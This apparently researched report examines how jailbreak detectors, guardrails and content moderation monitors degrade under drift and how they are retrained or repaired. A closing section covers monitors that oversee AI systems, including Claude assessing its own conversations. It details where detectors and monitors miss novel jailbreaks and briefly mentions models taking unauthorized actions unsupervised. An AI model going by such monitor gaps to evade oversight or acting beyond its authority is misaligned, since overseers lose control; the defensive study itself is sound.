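The 3,000 prompts use only 76 templates, an average of 39 prompts for each. A detector that has learned a template can recognize it with a different request inserted, which is much easier than recognizing a new template. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) illustrates the difference with a related kind of attack, instructions planted in text that an AI system reads. A classifier was 100% accurate with a random split, in which 70% of the test items began with the same 50 characters as a training item, but 75.5% accurate when most of the test attacks belonged to types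 withheld from training. Piet and colleagues tested on later data, which is harder than a random split, but many of those prompts still reuse earlier templates.

### What weekly retraining achieved

The main detector is a 3-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on the first month of data with human labels. Piet and colleagues left one version unchanged after that. In a second version, each week's detector labelled the next week's prompts, and the researchers then retrained it on all the data so far, treating those labels as correct. They trained a third version on true labels for every prompt, which would be too expensive to collect in practice.

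The fixed detector's false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. A service that receives 1,000 jailbreaks a day would go from missing 2 a day to missing 55. Over the whole period, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Weekly self-training cut the miss rate to 0.3%, the same as weekly retraining with true labels.

Self-training did much worse when people had labelled only the first week. These are the results at a false positive rate of 0.3%:

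| Human labels at the start | Retraining | Misses, fixed detector | Misses, self-training | Misses, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | Weekly | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| First week | Weekly | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| First week | Monthly | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| First week | Every two months | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

How often the detector retrained hardly mattered when it had true labels. With only one week of human labels, weekly self-training removed 40% of the misses, while self-training every two months removed none. Starting with a month of human labels made the schedule less important. In the last month of the data, these detectors missed 0.3% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false positive rate, whether they retrained weekly or monthly.

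Piet and colleagues also tried to save computing time by keeping only the prompts the detector was least certain about. At a false positive rate of 1%, misses rose from 0.2% with all the data to 2.2% with half of it and 3.2% with a tenth, compared with 2.0% for the fixed detector. In self-training, the detector labels its own training data, and it is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is uncertain about, so selecting those prompts concentrates its mistakes. Selecting uncertain items makes more sense when people label them, as in OpenAI's moderation work.

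The choice of model mattered too. For a model a third of the size, self-training reduced misses only from 6.5% to 5.4%. When the researchers retrained just a final layer on top of the larger model, self-training increased misses from 3.6% to 4.4%. With true labels, both detectors missed 0.3% or less. The researchers repeated the main comparison ten times, but each of the other results comes from a single run. The margin of error for the fixed detector was 2 percentage points, so small differences may be due to chance.

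Self-training looks easier on this dataset than it would be in practice, because one prompt in six is a jailbreak. At a recall of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, over 99% of the prompts that the detector labels as jailbreaks are jailbreaks. If only 1,000 of 1,000,000 daily prompts were jailbreaks, the same detector would correctly label 997 of them and wrongly label 999 harmless prompts. About half of its new jailbreak examples would then be harmless prompts. Piet and colleagues did not test self-training with jailbreaks this rare.

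### Why self-training needs slow change

Self-training fits a new classifier to the old one's answers. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* expresses this as a formula, in which h is the old classifier and x is a new item:

new classifier = the f that minimizes the sum of loss(f(x), h(x))

*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) adds that the old classifier's labels can get much worse when the data change a lot between rounds. Because the true label, y, does not appear in the formula, the new classifier can improve on the old one only by using information about where the new items lie.

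Suppose a single number describes each prompt. Harmless prompts are spread evenly from 10 to 14 and jailbreaks from 16 to 20, so training puts the boundary at 15, the middle of the gap. Both groups then move down by 0.5 a week. After one week, the jailbreaks run from 15.5 to 19.5, so the old boundary still labels every prompt correctly, and retraining moves it to 14.5, the middle of the new gap. After eight weeks, both groups have moved down by 4, and weekly retraining has moved the boundary to 11 without any errors.

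If the groups make the same move in one week, the jailbreaks run from 12 to 16, and the detector, with its boundary at 15, labels three-quarters of them as harmless. Retraining on these labels leaves the boundary at 15, because that is where the labels change. Further rounds leave it there too, so the mistake is permanent unless someone supplies correct labels. Retraining less often has a similar effect to a faster change. If the groups move by 0.5 a week but the detector retrains every four weeks, it mislabels a quarter of the jailbreaks at the first retraining and then stops adapting.

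*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves a limit on how far errors can grow when each step is small:

error after T rounds ≤ e^(cT) × (α₀ + a term that shrinks as 1/√n)

Here α₀ is the first classifier's error, n is the number of unlabelled items in each round, and c is a constant. The limit grows by the same factor every round, so a small initial error can become a large one. The limit describes a worst case, and errors in Piet and colleagues' main test stayed low for nine months, but it is consistent with their finding that the quality of the first labels matters.

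Malware detection researchers call the failure "self-poisoning". *LFreeDA* (2025) warns that errors spread rapidly when the change is severe. The *ADAPT* method (2025) tries to prevent this by adjusting how confident a prediction must be before the detector learns from it. That helps only if confidence falls along with accuracy, but Sahoo and colleagues' toxicity classifier kept making high-confidence predictions after it had become no better than guessing.

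Self-training also cannot teach a detector a new rule, because the detector's own labels follow the old one. Piet and colleagues exclude this case by assuming the correct label for a given prompt never changes.

### A second system that looks for harmful effects

Piet and colleagues expected self-training to fail on radically new attacks, so they tested the detector on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that their data did not include. Among the prompts that got a harmful answer, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

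Their second system detects jailbreaks by their effect, whether or not the wording is familiar. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request that came with it, then tests whether the same jailbreak also makes a model answer other harmful requests, each about a different type of harm. If the answers cover at least five of ten types, the system flags the prompt. It caught 51% and 79% of the machine-generated jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers.

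On the 2023 data, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 1%. It cannot block the first harmful answer, because it needs that answer as a starting point. But it can find examples of a new attack for people to label, and a self-trained detector lacks those examples after a shock.

Using it as an automatic second check is less attractive in ordinary times. Using the two systems together reduced the share of jailbreaks missed from 0.2% to 0.1% but raised the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. On a service that gets 1,000,000 prompts a day, 1,000 of them jailbreaks, this would catch about one more jailbreak a day and add about 1,000 false flags.

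### A commercial guardrail in 2026

The 2023 data are now mainly of historical interest because they consist of jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and that worked in a single message. Later attacks can be much harder for a fixed monitor to catch. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that existing guardrails (safety classifiers that screen a model's inputs or outputs) blocked as few as 12% of attacks from jailbreak methods absent from their training. Its own guardrail updates itself when it detects unfamiliar prompts, and it blocked all the attacks after a median of two updates.

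*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test with real dates. It describes a system that has updated the security company Sangfor's guardrail since April 2026. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor. When staff confirm that a new jailbreak technique or category of harm is getting past the guardrail, they give the system at least 30 examples. Language models then write and check about 4,000 labelled prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The system retrains the guardrail from its base model on a selection of these plus the data from earlier rounds. It releases the new version only if F1 on the new threat is at least 0.95 and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat.

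An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data. On six threats that Ming and colleagues studied in detail, the original guardrail's F1 ranged from 0.22 to 0.84. After all six updates, it ranged from 0.96 to 0.99, and scores on general safety tests had barely changed.

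Self-training would have been risky here because the original guardrail's errors would have become training labels. For one new category of harm, the guardrail caught only 43% of harmful prompts, so it would have labelled the other 57% as harmless. For one new jailbreak technique, it caught 97% of harmful prompts but also flagged 67% of harmless prompts written in the same style. Ming and colleagues require human confirmation partly to make the system harder to poison.

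Even after several updates for other threats, the guardrail's F1 on a threat that had not yet had its own update was only 3 to 11 points higher than the original guardrail's. Frequent retraining therefore shortened each period of weakness without preventing new ones. The 16 to 24 hours also exclude the time before staff notice a threat and start to investigate it.

### Waiting for the schedule or for an alarm

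The cost of a shock depends on how long an operator waits before starting an update and how long the update takes:

extra misses = extra misses per day × (days until the update starts + days the update takes)

Suppose a shock adds 160 misses a day and an update takes two days. If updates start weekly and the shock is equally likely to arrive at any point in the week, the average wait for the next update is 3.5 days, so the shock causes an average of 160 × 5.5 = 880 extra misses. The total is 320 if the shock comes just before a scheduled update and 1,440 if it comes just after one. If an alarm instead triggers an update one day after the shock, the total is 160 × 3 = 480. If updates took one day, as Sangfor's roughly do, there would be 320 extra misses with the alarm and an average of 720 with the weekly schedule.

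When an alarm signals a real shock, the extra update prevents 400 misses on average, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than those misses would. With nine false alarms for every real shock, the operator runs ten updates to prevent 400 misses, or 40 per update.

Scheduling updates more often can also shorten the wait. If each update must finish before the next begins, the operator can start one every two days. This gives a mean wait of one day and 480 misses, the same as with the alarm, but the operator runs three and a half times as many updates as on the weekly schedule.

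These figures hold only if one update repairs the monitor completely. A scheduled update that starts an hour after the shock has almost no examples to learn from, so the number of misses under the weekly schedule is probably higher. If the update relies on self-training, the 160 daily misses may continue.

### When triggered updates do worse

Simulations show how much the example depends on a reliable alarm. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared scheduled and triggered retraining in 3,933 runs, with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 updates in each run that allowed retraining. After a sudden change in artificial data, models retrained on a schedule were 70.3% accurate, compared with 61.8% for models retrained when their error rate rose, 61.4% for those retrained when a statistical test detected drift, and 48.9% for those never retrained.

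The triggers performed worse because they used their updates badly. On average across settings, the error-rate trigger used 66% to 77% of its updates before the change, in response to random variation. The drift test often failed to fire, and when the change was gradual it used only 30% of its updates. When harm is rare, the drift test can instead fire too often. On a set of payments of which 3.5% were fraudulent, it used up all its updates on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations.

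This does not refute the worked example, in which the operator can always run one more update. Dasari's limits were strict, and the artificial changes came halfway through each run, when the schedule still had about half its updates left. The model was also linear and received correct labels immediately. Late labels would delay any trigger based on errors. In malware detection, *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that retraining only after a drift alarm gave about the same accuracy as retraining every period.

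An operator can keep the weekly schedule and also update the detector whenever an alarm goes off. If the alarm detected half of all shocks after one day, the worked example would average 680 misses. With the alarm alone, the detector would not be updated after the shocks that the alarm failed to detect.

A fault in the data can also set off an alarm, and retraining then teaches the model the fault. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a more cautious policy that can alert staff instead of retraining, and that returns to the old model if the new one does badly in a trial on part of the traffic. Across 13 data streams, policies that retrained often did best when retraining was cheap. At higher costs, the cautious policy beat scheduled retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and no retraining on four streams, each within a limited range of costs.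 On a stream with corrupted data, it returned to the old model but still lost to policies that kept retraining. The extra caution therefore has a drawback, because a trial also delays good updates.

### When an update is worth its cost

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add the cost of updates to the cost of errors. If an update costs c, an error costs e and the model makes N predictions in each period, then

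total cost = e × N × (α × number of updates + sum of the error rates in all periods), where α = c / (e × N)

Regol and colleagues tested this on several datasets, including one about electricity prices. The best schedule in hindsight averaged 5.6 updates when the penalty for updating was low (α = 0.1) and none when it was high (α = 0.9). Methods that retrain after every drift alarm did fairly well with the low penalty, but they made just as many updates with the high one. Their own method, which forecasts how accurate the old and new models will be, averaged 2.5 updates with the low penalty and 0.1 with the high one.

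A monitor's operator should weight misses far more heavily than false flags in this formula. If misses rise from 2 to 55 among 1,000 jailbreaks in a million prompts, the overall error rate rises by only 0.005 percentage points. Without this heavier weight on misses, the formula will almost never justify an update.

Computing costs depend heavily on the schedule. Piet and colleagues retrained on all the data so far, so each update was larger than the last. Over a year, weekly updates would process 1 + 2 + … + 52 = 1,378 weeks' worth of data, while updates every four weeks would process 364. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) likewise found that retraining frequency greatly affected energy use. In retail forecasting, *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that retraining less often saved computing time without making forecasts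 less accurate. That is a reason to retrain less often in quiet periods and save the money for shocks.

How much retraining to do right after a sudden change depends on how long the new conditions will last. In *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift*, Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues (2025) prove that concentrating training immediately after the change is best if the expected remaining time gets shorter as the new conditions continue. If it gets longer, this may not be best, because most changes end quickly but those that persist tend to last. The proof assumes that data from the new conditions are available immediately, but labelled examples rarely are after a shock.

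Whatever the schedule, the old monitor stays in use until the update is ready. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, review prompts more strictly during this time. An alarm goes off when it detects jailbreaks that match no known attack method, and every later prompt in the stream then gets the stricter review. Adding this to two existing defences caught another 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that would have succeeded. But the version of the alarm that uses only the latest prompts detected 46% of new attack methods, and the version that uses the whole history detected 65%. The test streams also contained only attacks, whereas in ordinary traffic the stricter review would cover many harmless prompts too.

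## Faster repairs than full retraining

Sangfor's system took 16 to 24 hours to write thousands of training prompts and retrain a guardrail from its base model. An operator can repair a monitor faster by changing less of it. The operator can give a language model new instructions, correct a classifier's verdicts after it makes them, or retrain a small part of a model on its likely errors. Unlike self-training, all three methods use new information from outside the monitor.

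### Adding new words to a prompt

*Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studied English tweets about the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and four pandemic topics (Asian people, older people, masks and vaccines). Of 4,000 labelled tweets, 41% were hateful. Moderation services of the time did badly on them. Perspective, for example, caught 31% of the hateful tweets, and its precision was 49%, only slightly better than the 41% expected from random flagging.

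Their system, HateGuard, updates the instructions it gives to GPT-4:

1. Moderators collect 10 to 20 tweets at the start of a new wave of hate.
2. Software extracts keywords and checks which are new. In the tweets about masks, it found the target "antimaskers" and the insult "maskhole".
3. The software adds these words to a standard prompt.
4. GPT-4 answers a series of questions about each tweet: whether it mentions a group or a named person, whether it contains an insult, whether the insult is aimed at that target, and whether it incites hatred. It then gives a verdict.
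5. The tweets it flags supply more new words. The list for masks grew from 3 entries to 39.

The researchers compared HateGuard with a BERT classifier trained on older hate speech, which they retrained each quarter on labelled tweets from earlier quarters. In the first quarter, before any retraining, BERT caught 34% of hateful tweets and HateGuard caught 94%. By the fourth quarter, with about 3,000 labelled tweets from earlier quarters available, BERT caught 80% and HateGuard 92%. Retraining closed most of the gap, but only after the worst of several waves of hate had passed.

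### How much the new words helped

Vishwamitra and colleagues also gave GPT-4 an ordinary prompt, without the new words or the series of questions. Averaged over the six topics, recall was 90% with this prompt and 93% with HateGuard, while precision was 75% and 94%, so HateGuard's main advantage was fewer false flags. New words should mainly help a model catch more hate, which suggests that the questions mattered more, but neither was tested alone. GPT-4 also came out in 2023, after all three events, so its training data may already have included words like "maskhole".

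The questions also had the advantage of closely matching the human labellers' instructions, which asked about targets, insults and whether the insults were aimed at the targets. This is a sensible design because a monitor should apply its operator's definition of hate. But the older classifiers had learned other definitions, so some of their apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as hate.

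The 94% precision also depends on hate being common in the test. Judging from the published averages, HateGuard flagged about 4% of harmless tweets, which would mean 40,000 false flags a day on the imagined platform. Asking GPT-4 several questions about every post would also be expensive. Such a prompt is better suited to the second step of a two-step monitor.

### What newer models change

Newer models do not automatically do better on these topics. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, tested several on a benchmark covering the same six. They also updated an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 540 examples that language models had written and labelled. These are the F1 scores:

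| Topic | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama | Llama, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 0.855 | 0.819 | 0.670 | 0.838 |
| Russia and Ukraine | 0.815 | 0.716 | 0.652 | 0.779 |
| US Capitol | 0.579 | 0.271 | 0.550 | 0.737 |
| Vaccines | 0.547 | 0.345 | 0.599 | 0.730 |
| Older people | 0.521 | 0.408 | 0.498 | 0.685 |
| Masks | 0.390 | 0.298 | 0.584 | 0.704 |
| All | 0.698 | 0.588 | 0.610 | 0.767 |

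These models are much newer than the tweets, so a lack of training data about the events is unlikely to explain their low scores. The commercial models did well on hate against nationalities and ethnic groups, but badly on insults aimed at people for their views on masks, vaccines or Donald Trump. Many definitions of hate speech do not protect groups defined by such views, but Vishwamitra and colleagues' labelling instructions listed anti-maskers and anti-vaxxers as possible targets, so the models were probably applying a narrower definition. If so, the most useful change to the prompt would be to state which groups the policy covers.

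Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to missed hate and report that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 1% of the hate on the Capitol topic. The 1% figure is inconsistent with the model's F1 of 0.414, which requires a recall of at least 26%. They did not test HateGuard's prompt on the newer models.

Newer models recognize more of the recent slang. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 974 Chinese expressions that look harmless but have acquired a toxic meaning, such as "Android" for a person of low status. Without a search tool, GPT-4o detected 56% of the sentences that used such terms to cause harm, and the newer Gemini 3 Flash detected 92%. A small model that the researchers trained to look up unfamiliar terms detected 93%, and its scores imply that it wrongly flagged only 2 of 134 harmless sentences.

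Looking terms up online could replace updating a prompt by hand, but this test favours search because the researchers counted a term as toxic only if the first page of Google results showed the toxic meaning. A slur coined that morning would not have counted as toxic, and a search might find nothing about it.

Shieldstral, like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, accepts a written policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes running Shieldstral ten times on each post, once for each type of harm. Editing the policy takes minutes, but *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the speed of an update depends on how long people need to write, evaluate and trial the new text.

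Language models can also judge the same post differently on different attempts, as Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Case as Judge*. Their alternative stores a platform's rules as a library of labelled example posts. For each new post, the system finds the 16 most similar examples and takes a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough. Staff can change a rule by relabelling examples. If no example is similar enough, a person reviews the post, which is a sensible default for an unfamiliar event. Adding new examples takes longer than relabelling old ones, because each new example needs its own similarity threshold, which the system sets using labelled posts.

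### Correcting a classifier's verdicts

Sandoval and Topcu's method, Regime-Conditional Verification, works on classifiers built from language models. Such a classifier represents more about a text than it needs for its own verdict, and a second, much smaller model can use the rest. For Llama Guard 3, the second model takes 4,096 internal numbers, z, and calculates

probability that the verdict is right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

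Training sets the weights w and the constant b from examples labelled under the operator's policy. If the probability is below 50%, the system reverses the verdict. It uses one set of weights for "safe" verdicts, which can only be wrong by missing harm, and another for "unsafe" verdicts, which can only be wrong by blocking something harmless. Separate weights gave better agreement with the policy than shared ones in all 60 paired comparisons.

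Sandoval and Topcu tested the correction with three classifiers on two datasets, and it caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed. The 81% was for a classifier called Beaver on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, where the correction also raised the share of harmless items blocked from 1.8% to 8.8%. This test involved no drift, because Beaver had learned a different policy in training from the one the researchers wanted.

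Whether this trade is good depends on how common harm is. The published figures imply that a little over half of the test items were unsafe. Out of 1,000 such items, Beaver would miss about 205 unsafe ones, and the correction would catch about 165 of those while blocking about 32 more harmless items. At the same error rates, the imagined platform would catch about 305 more of its 1,000 daily scams and wrongly flag about 70,000 more posts. An operator would therefore have to fit the correction to traffic with a realistic rate of harm. The correction would then reverse far fewer "safe" verdicts and catch less harm.

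The method can also teach a classifier a new rule. The researchers' rule treated a reply as unsafe if it agreed to help with a harmful request, even if it contained nothing harmful yet. Nobody had trained Llama Guard 3 or Beaver on this rule. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the correction raised their recall for the new rule to within 1.8 percentage points of their recall for familiar ones. This is promising for cases like Meta's hostage footage, where the policy changed but the videos did not, as long as the change depends on something the classifier represents.

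The correction caught 70% of the harmful items Llama Guard missed on PKU-SafeRLHF when it used the classifier's internal numbers, but 22% when it used only the final score. Llama Guard is often confident when it misses harm, so its score does little to help find those errors.

### Repairs within a label budget

Sandoval and Topcu also tested repairs on Llama Guard 3, using the same kind of simulated drift as in their alarm tests. After each alarm, the system obtained labels for 300 items and refitted the correction. It then tested the result on another 300 labelled items and accepted the repair if recall and the false positive rate were no more than 5 percentage points worse than before the drift. If the repair failed, the system could collect 300 more training labels at a time, up to a total of 1,200, before fine-tuning the classifier.

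The system accepted a repair in 79 of 100 cases, 64 of them at the first attempt. A repair typically required 600 labels, including those for the test. But the accepted repairs changed recall by a median of only 1.4 percentage points. Recall rose in 44 cases, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. Many of the 79 may have met the minimum recall without any repair, because their median recall beforehand was 79%. The paper gives the minimum for only one case, where it was 76%.

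The acceptance test is also imprecise. In that same case, only 47 of the 300 test items were unsafe, so each one changed recall by about 2 points. The repair failed the test, so the researchers fine-tuned the classifier, but on a larger set of 2,820 items even the original classifier met the standard. The fine-tuning used 480 labelled items and took about six minutes on one graphics processor. It raised recall by 6 points but increased the false positive rate from 4.7% to 7.5%. Adding a refitted correction lowered that rate to about 3% and left recall about 3 points above the original classifier's.

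### Retraining on likely errors

DriftGuard, the system by Xin and colleagues that tracks several warning signs, changes the classifier itself. It uses LoRA, a method that freezes most of a model and trains a small set of added weights. Each update uses 800 recent comments:

- 280 toxic comments to which the classifier gave low scores
- 200 toxic comments about identity groups that it was likely to miss
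- 200 harmless comments to which it gave high scores
- 120 comments about which it was uncertain

The harmless comments are there to stop the classifier from learning to flag everything.

In the first test, Xin and colleagues trained a classifier on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on comments from 2017. The update raised recall from 84.5% to 87.8%. The false positive rate, calculated from the reported accuracy, stayed at about 21%, so the classifier did improve. Updating on 800 random comments, half of them toxic, gave a recall of 85.0%. The paper also reports that random selection left fewer toxic comments undetected, which contradicts its lower recall on the same test comments.

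The second test moved a classifier from Jigsaw's toxic comments to DynaHate, a hate speech dataset designed to be difficult for classifiers. Recall rose much more, from 71.1% to 85.2%, but the false positive rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%. Accuracy after the update was 60%, compared with 55% for flagging every comment.

Much of the gain in recall may come from a new threshold. Xin and colleagues reset the threshold after each update to aim for 85% recall, and the updated classifier achieved almost exactly that on DynaHate. The classifier that wasn't updated kept the threshold set on Jigsaw data. A fairer comparison would have reset its threshold too, since an operator can do that without retraining, as Meta did in October 2023.

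The DynaHate result is also weaker evidence about world events because the two datasets differ in who wrote the comments, why they wrote them, and whether the labels mark toxicity or hate. After an earthquake or an attack, a platform still has mostly the same users and rules, and much of its traffic is unrelated to the event. The Civil Comments test is closer to this situation, but it measures change over time without isolating any event.

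DriftGuard's alarm for broad changes in wording probably has too high a threshold. The threshold is 0.30, but the measured change was 0.08 on Civil Comments and 0.28 on DynaHate. The alarm therefore did not go off on either, even though the DynaHate test replaced the entire dataset.

### The cost in labels and access

The table assumes that a reviewer needs one minute per label.

| Repair | Labels | Reviewer time | Computing | Access needed |
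|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateGuard | 10–20 example posts | Under half an hour | No training, but several GPT-4 questions per post | The prompt |
| Sandoval and Topcu's correction | Typically 600, at most 1,500 | 10 to 25 hours | Refitting on an ordinary processor | The classifier's internal numbers |
| DriftGuard, on DynaHate | 3,000 | 50 hours | One round of training on 800 comments | The model's weights |

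The figure for HateGuard does not include the labels needed to check that the new prompt works. Fitting the correction initially also took about 9,000 to 13,000 labelled items per dataset. The researchers got these labels from GPT-5-Nano, a language model that agreed with human labels on 92% to 93% of items. This is much cheaper than human review, but the correction would learn any mistakes the labelling model made about a recent event.

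Each DriftGuard update uses 800 comments, but the method needs more labels than that. To find toxic comments with low scores, someone must already know which comments are toxic. The researchers had labels for all 3,000 recent DynaHate comments. They used half to set the threshold and chose the 800 from the other half.

### Knowing what is new

All these repairs depend on a person or program recognizing the new kind of harm. HateGuard relies on moderators to find the first tweets. Its software checks new words partly against WordNet, a dictionary database, so it may overlook an old word with a new meaning, such as "Android" in Cui and colleagues' collection.

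Sandoval and Topcu prove that if their method's error estimates are calibrated, the average estimate equals the classifier's true error rate. They also point out that drift can break the calibration. After an event, the system might estimate that 5% of "safe" verdicts are wrong when the true figure is 20%, and leave most of the errors in place. Refitting fixes this only if an alarm goes off. The system collected no labels for the two simulated campaigns that the alarm missed, so nobody could tell whether those campaigns had done any harm.

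Studies of similar small models, known as probes, give further reason for caution. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes that detect harmful requests. A threshold set on one dataset did not work on another, and on a new set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations. These probes detect harm, whereas Sandoval and Topcu's detect errors, so the failure rates may differ.

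Finding the first examples can take longer than the repair. Suppose the imagined platform receives 500 scams of a new kind the day after the earthquake, among 99,900 genuine appeals, and its monitor misses all of them. Even if reviewers looked only at posts about the earthquake, they would find just one or two scams in 300 posts. They would have to read about 4,000 posts, which would take 67 hours, to find the 20 examples that a HateGuard update might use. Reports from users who recognized the scam could supply these examples much sooner.

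## Monitors that oversee AI systems

Companies that run AI models get fewer reports of this kind. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a scam has no reason to report it, and the victims rarely learn that a chatbot was involved. So the companies depend on monitors to catch misuse by users. They also need monitors to catch unauthorized actions by the model itself, a growing concern now that models work for hours without supervision.

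### How Claude assesses its own conversations

Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude check its own conversations for misuse. After each reply, software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, list what Claude then reports:

- whether the user may have asked for something harmful
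- the type of harm
- a priority score, which shows how urgently a person should look at the conversation
- whether it turned the request down
- the reason for its assessment, in one sentence

Anthropic runs the assessments in the background and does not use them to block replies. Users do not see the assessments, which do not become part of the later conversation, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an account of the method on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Every night, software groups the flags by customer, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team.

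A separate monitor would have to read the whole conversation, along with a long set of safety rules. Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory, so it only has to read the instruction and write a few words. 凤凰网 reports that this adds under 2% to computing, compared with nearly a quarter for some separate monitors. With so little extra computing, a company can check every conversation instead of a sample. This is useful in a shock, when nobody knows in advance which conversations to sample.

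Anthropic used two stages to train Claude to write safety assessments. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. This stage trained Claude only on the assessments, so that it would not also learn from the harmful requests. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for a valid format, correct answers about the harm and the refusal, and priority scores close to the stronger model's.

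### Agreement with another model

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is itself a language model following written instructions, so these figures measure how often two models agree, which can differ greatly from how often Claude is right.

Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier catches 700 of them, with no false flags. Self-assessment catches 78% of those, or 546. It might catch none of the other 300 or all of them, so its true recall could be anywhere from 55% to 85%. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because harm that only Claude detects counts as a false flag.

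Training may also have made agreement easier. Claude learned from another model's assessments, and if that model is the classifier in the test, or a closely related one, part of the 78% comes from imitation. The test would then count any mistakes Claude copied from that model's interpretation of the rules as correct answers.

This matters most during a shock. If a new kind of fraud appears and both models mistake it for ordinary business, their agreement stays at 78% while recall falls. Anthropic would need people to independently label some conversations to detect the drop.

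### Model size and unfamiliar harms

Assessment quality depends heavily on the model. 凤凰网 reported a test of four model sizes in which the smallest had a recall of about 16% and the largest 96%, both at a false positive rate of 1%. The 96% may come from different test conversations than the 78% for Fable 5, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Much of the known misuse involves less powerful models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users worked with Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and it concerned illicit distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). Fable 5 came out only in June, so attackers had little time to adopt it, and the published cases are not typical. Still, the 78% figure is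 for a model that hardly appears in these cases, and self-assessment may be weaker on the models that appear more often.

Anthropic also tested Claude after removing all examples of either cyberattacks or fraud from its self-assessment training data. Recall on the missing category barely fell, and for fraud it ranged from 80% to over 90%. By comparison, Ming and colleagues' guardrail caught only 43% of harmful prompts in one category that was new to it.

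The result is encouraging, but the test is easier than a real shock. Claude's general training covered fraud and hacking before it was trained to write assessments, but it included nothing about a software flaw discovered last week or a charity that scammers invented after a recent earthquake. The test shows that Claude can apply knowledge from general training to a category missing from its assessment training, but it doesn't measure how Claude performs without that knowledge.

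### Misuse that other monitors missed

The strongest evidence that self-assessment adds something is a report by Zhang and colleagues that it found large-scale misuse no other method had identified. In one investigation described by 凤凰网, self-assessment flagged a single customer for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led staff to a group that was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automate romance and investment scams.

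These finds show that the other monitors had gaps, but they are little evidence of recall. A monitor that caught one in ten of those 100,000 violations would still have flagged one account 10,000 times.

Grouping by customer also makes a 1% false positive rate easier to tolerate. Suppose staff review any account with at least three flags in a day. A harmless customer with 20 conversations that day, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being reviewed. A customer whose 20 conversations are all harmful would almost certainly be reviewed.

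That calculation treats false flags as independent. They would not be independent for a company that tests its clients' computer security, because nearly all its conversations look suspicious for the same reason. If each conversation had a 20% chance of a false flag, the account would reach three flags on 79% of days. Grouping therefore removes scattered errors very well, but it removes hardly any systematic errors, which are the main kind that a sudden event causes.

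### The rise in cyberattacks since September 2026

Attackers had already begun to use Claude differently before the autumn. In late 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign that targeted about thirty organizations and used Claude Code to do most of the work autonomously. Zhang and colleagues note that by September 2026, criminals and politically motivated hackers were running similar campaigns.

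On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

If that is right, the main change for a misuse monitor is in prevalence, the easiest kind of shift to handle. But harmless traffic also changes. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) points out that most people who ask an AI model for security help are defenders, and that the same tool can protect a network or break into one. During a wave of attacks, more defenders will paste in malicious code and ask what it does.

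The table applies the rates for Fable 5 to an imagined service with 1,000,000 conversations a day, treating the stronger classifier's verdicts as correct. In the last row, 50,000 harmless security questions, with an invented false positive rate of 10%, replace the same number of other harmless conversations.

| Day | Harmful | Caught | Missed | False flags | All flags | Precision |
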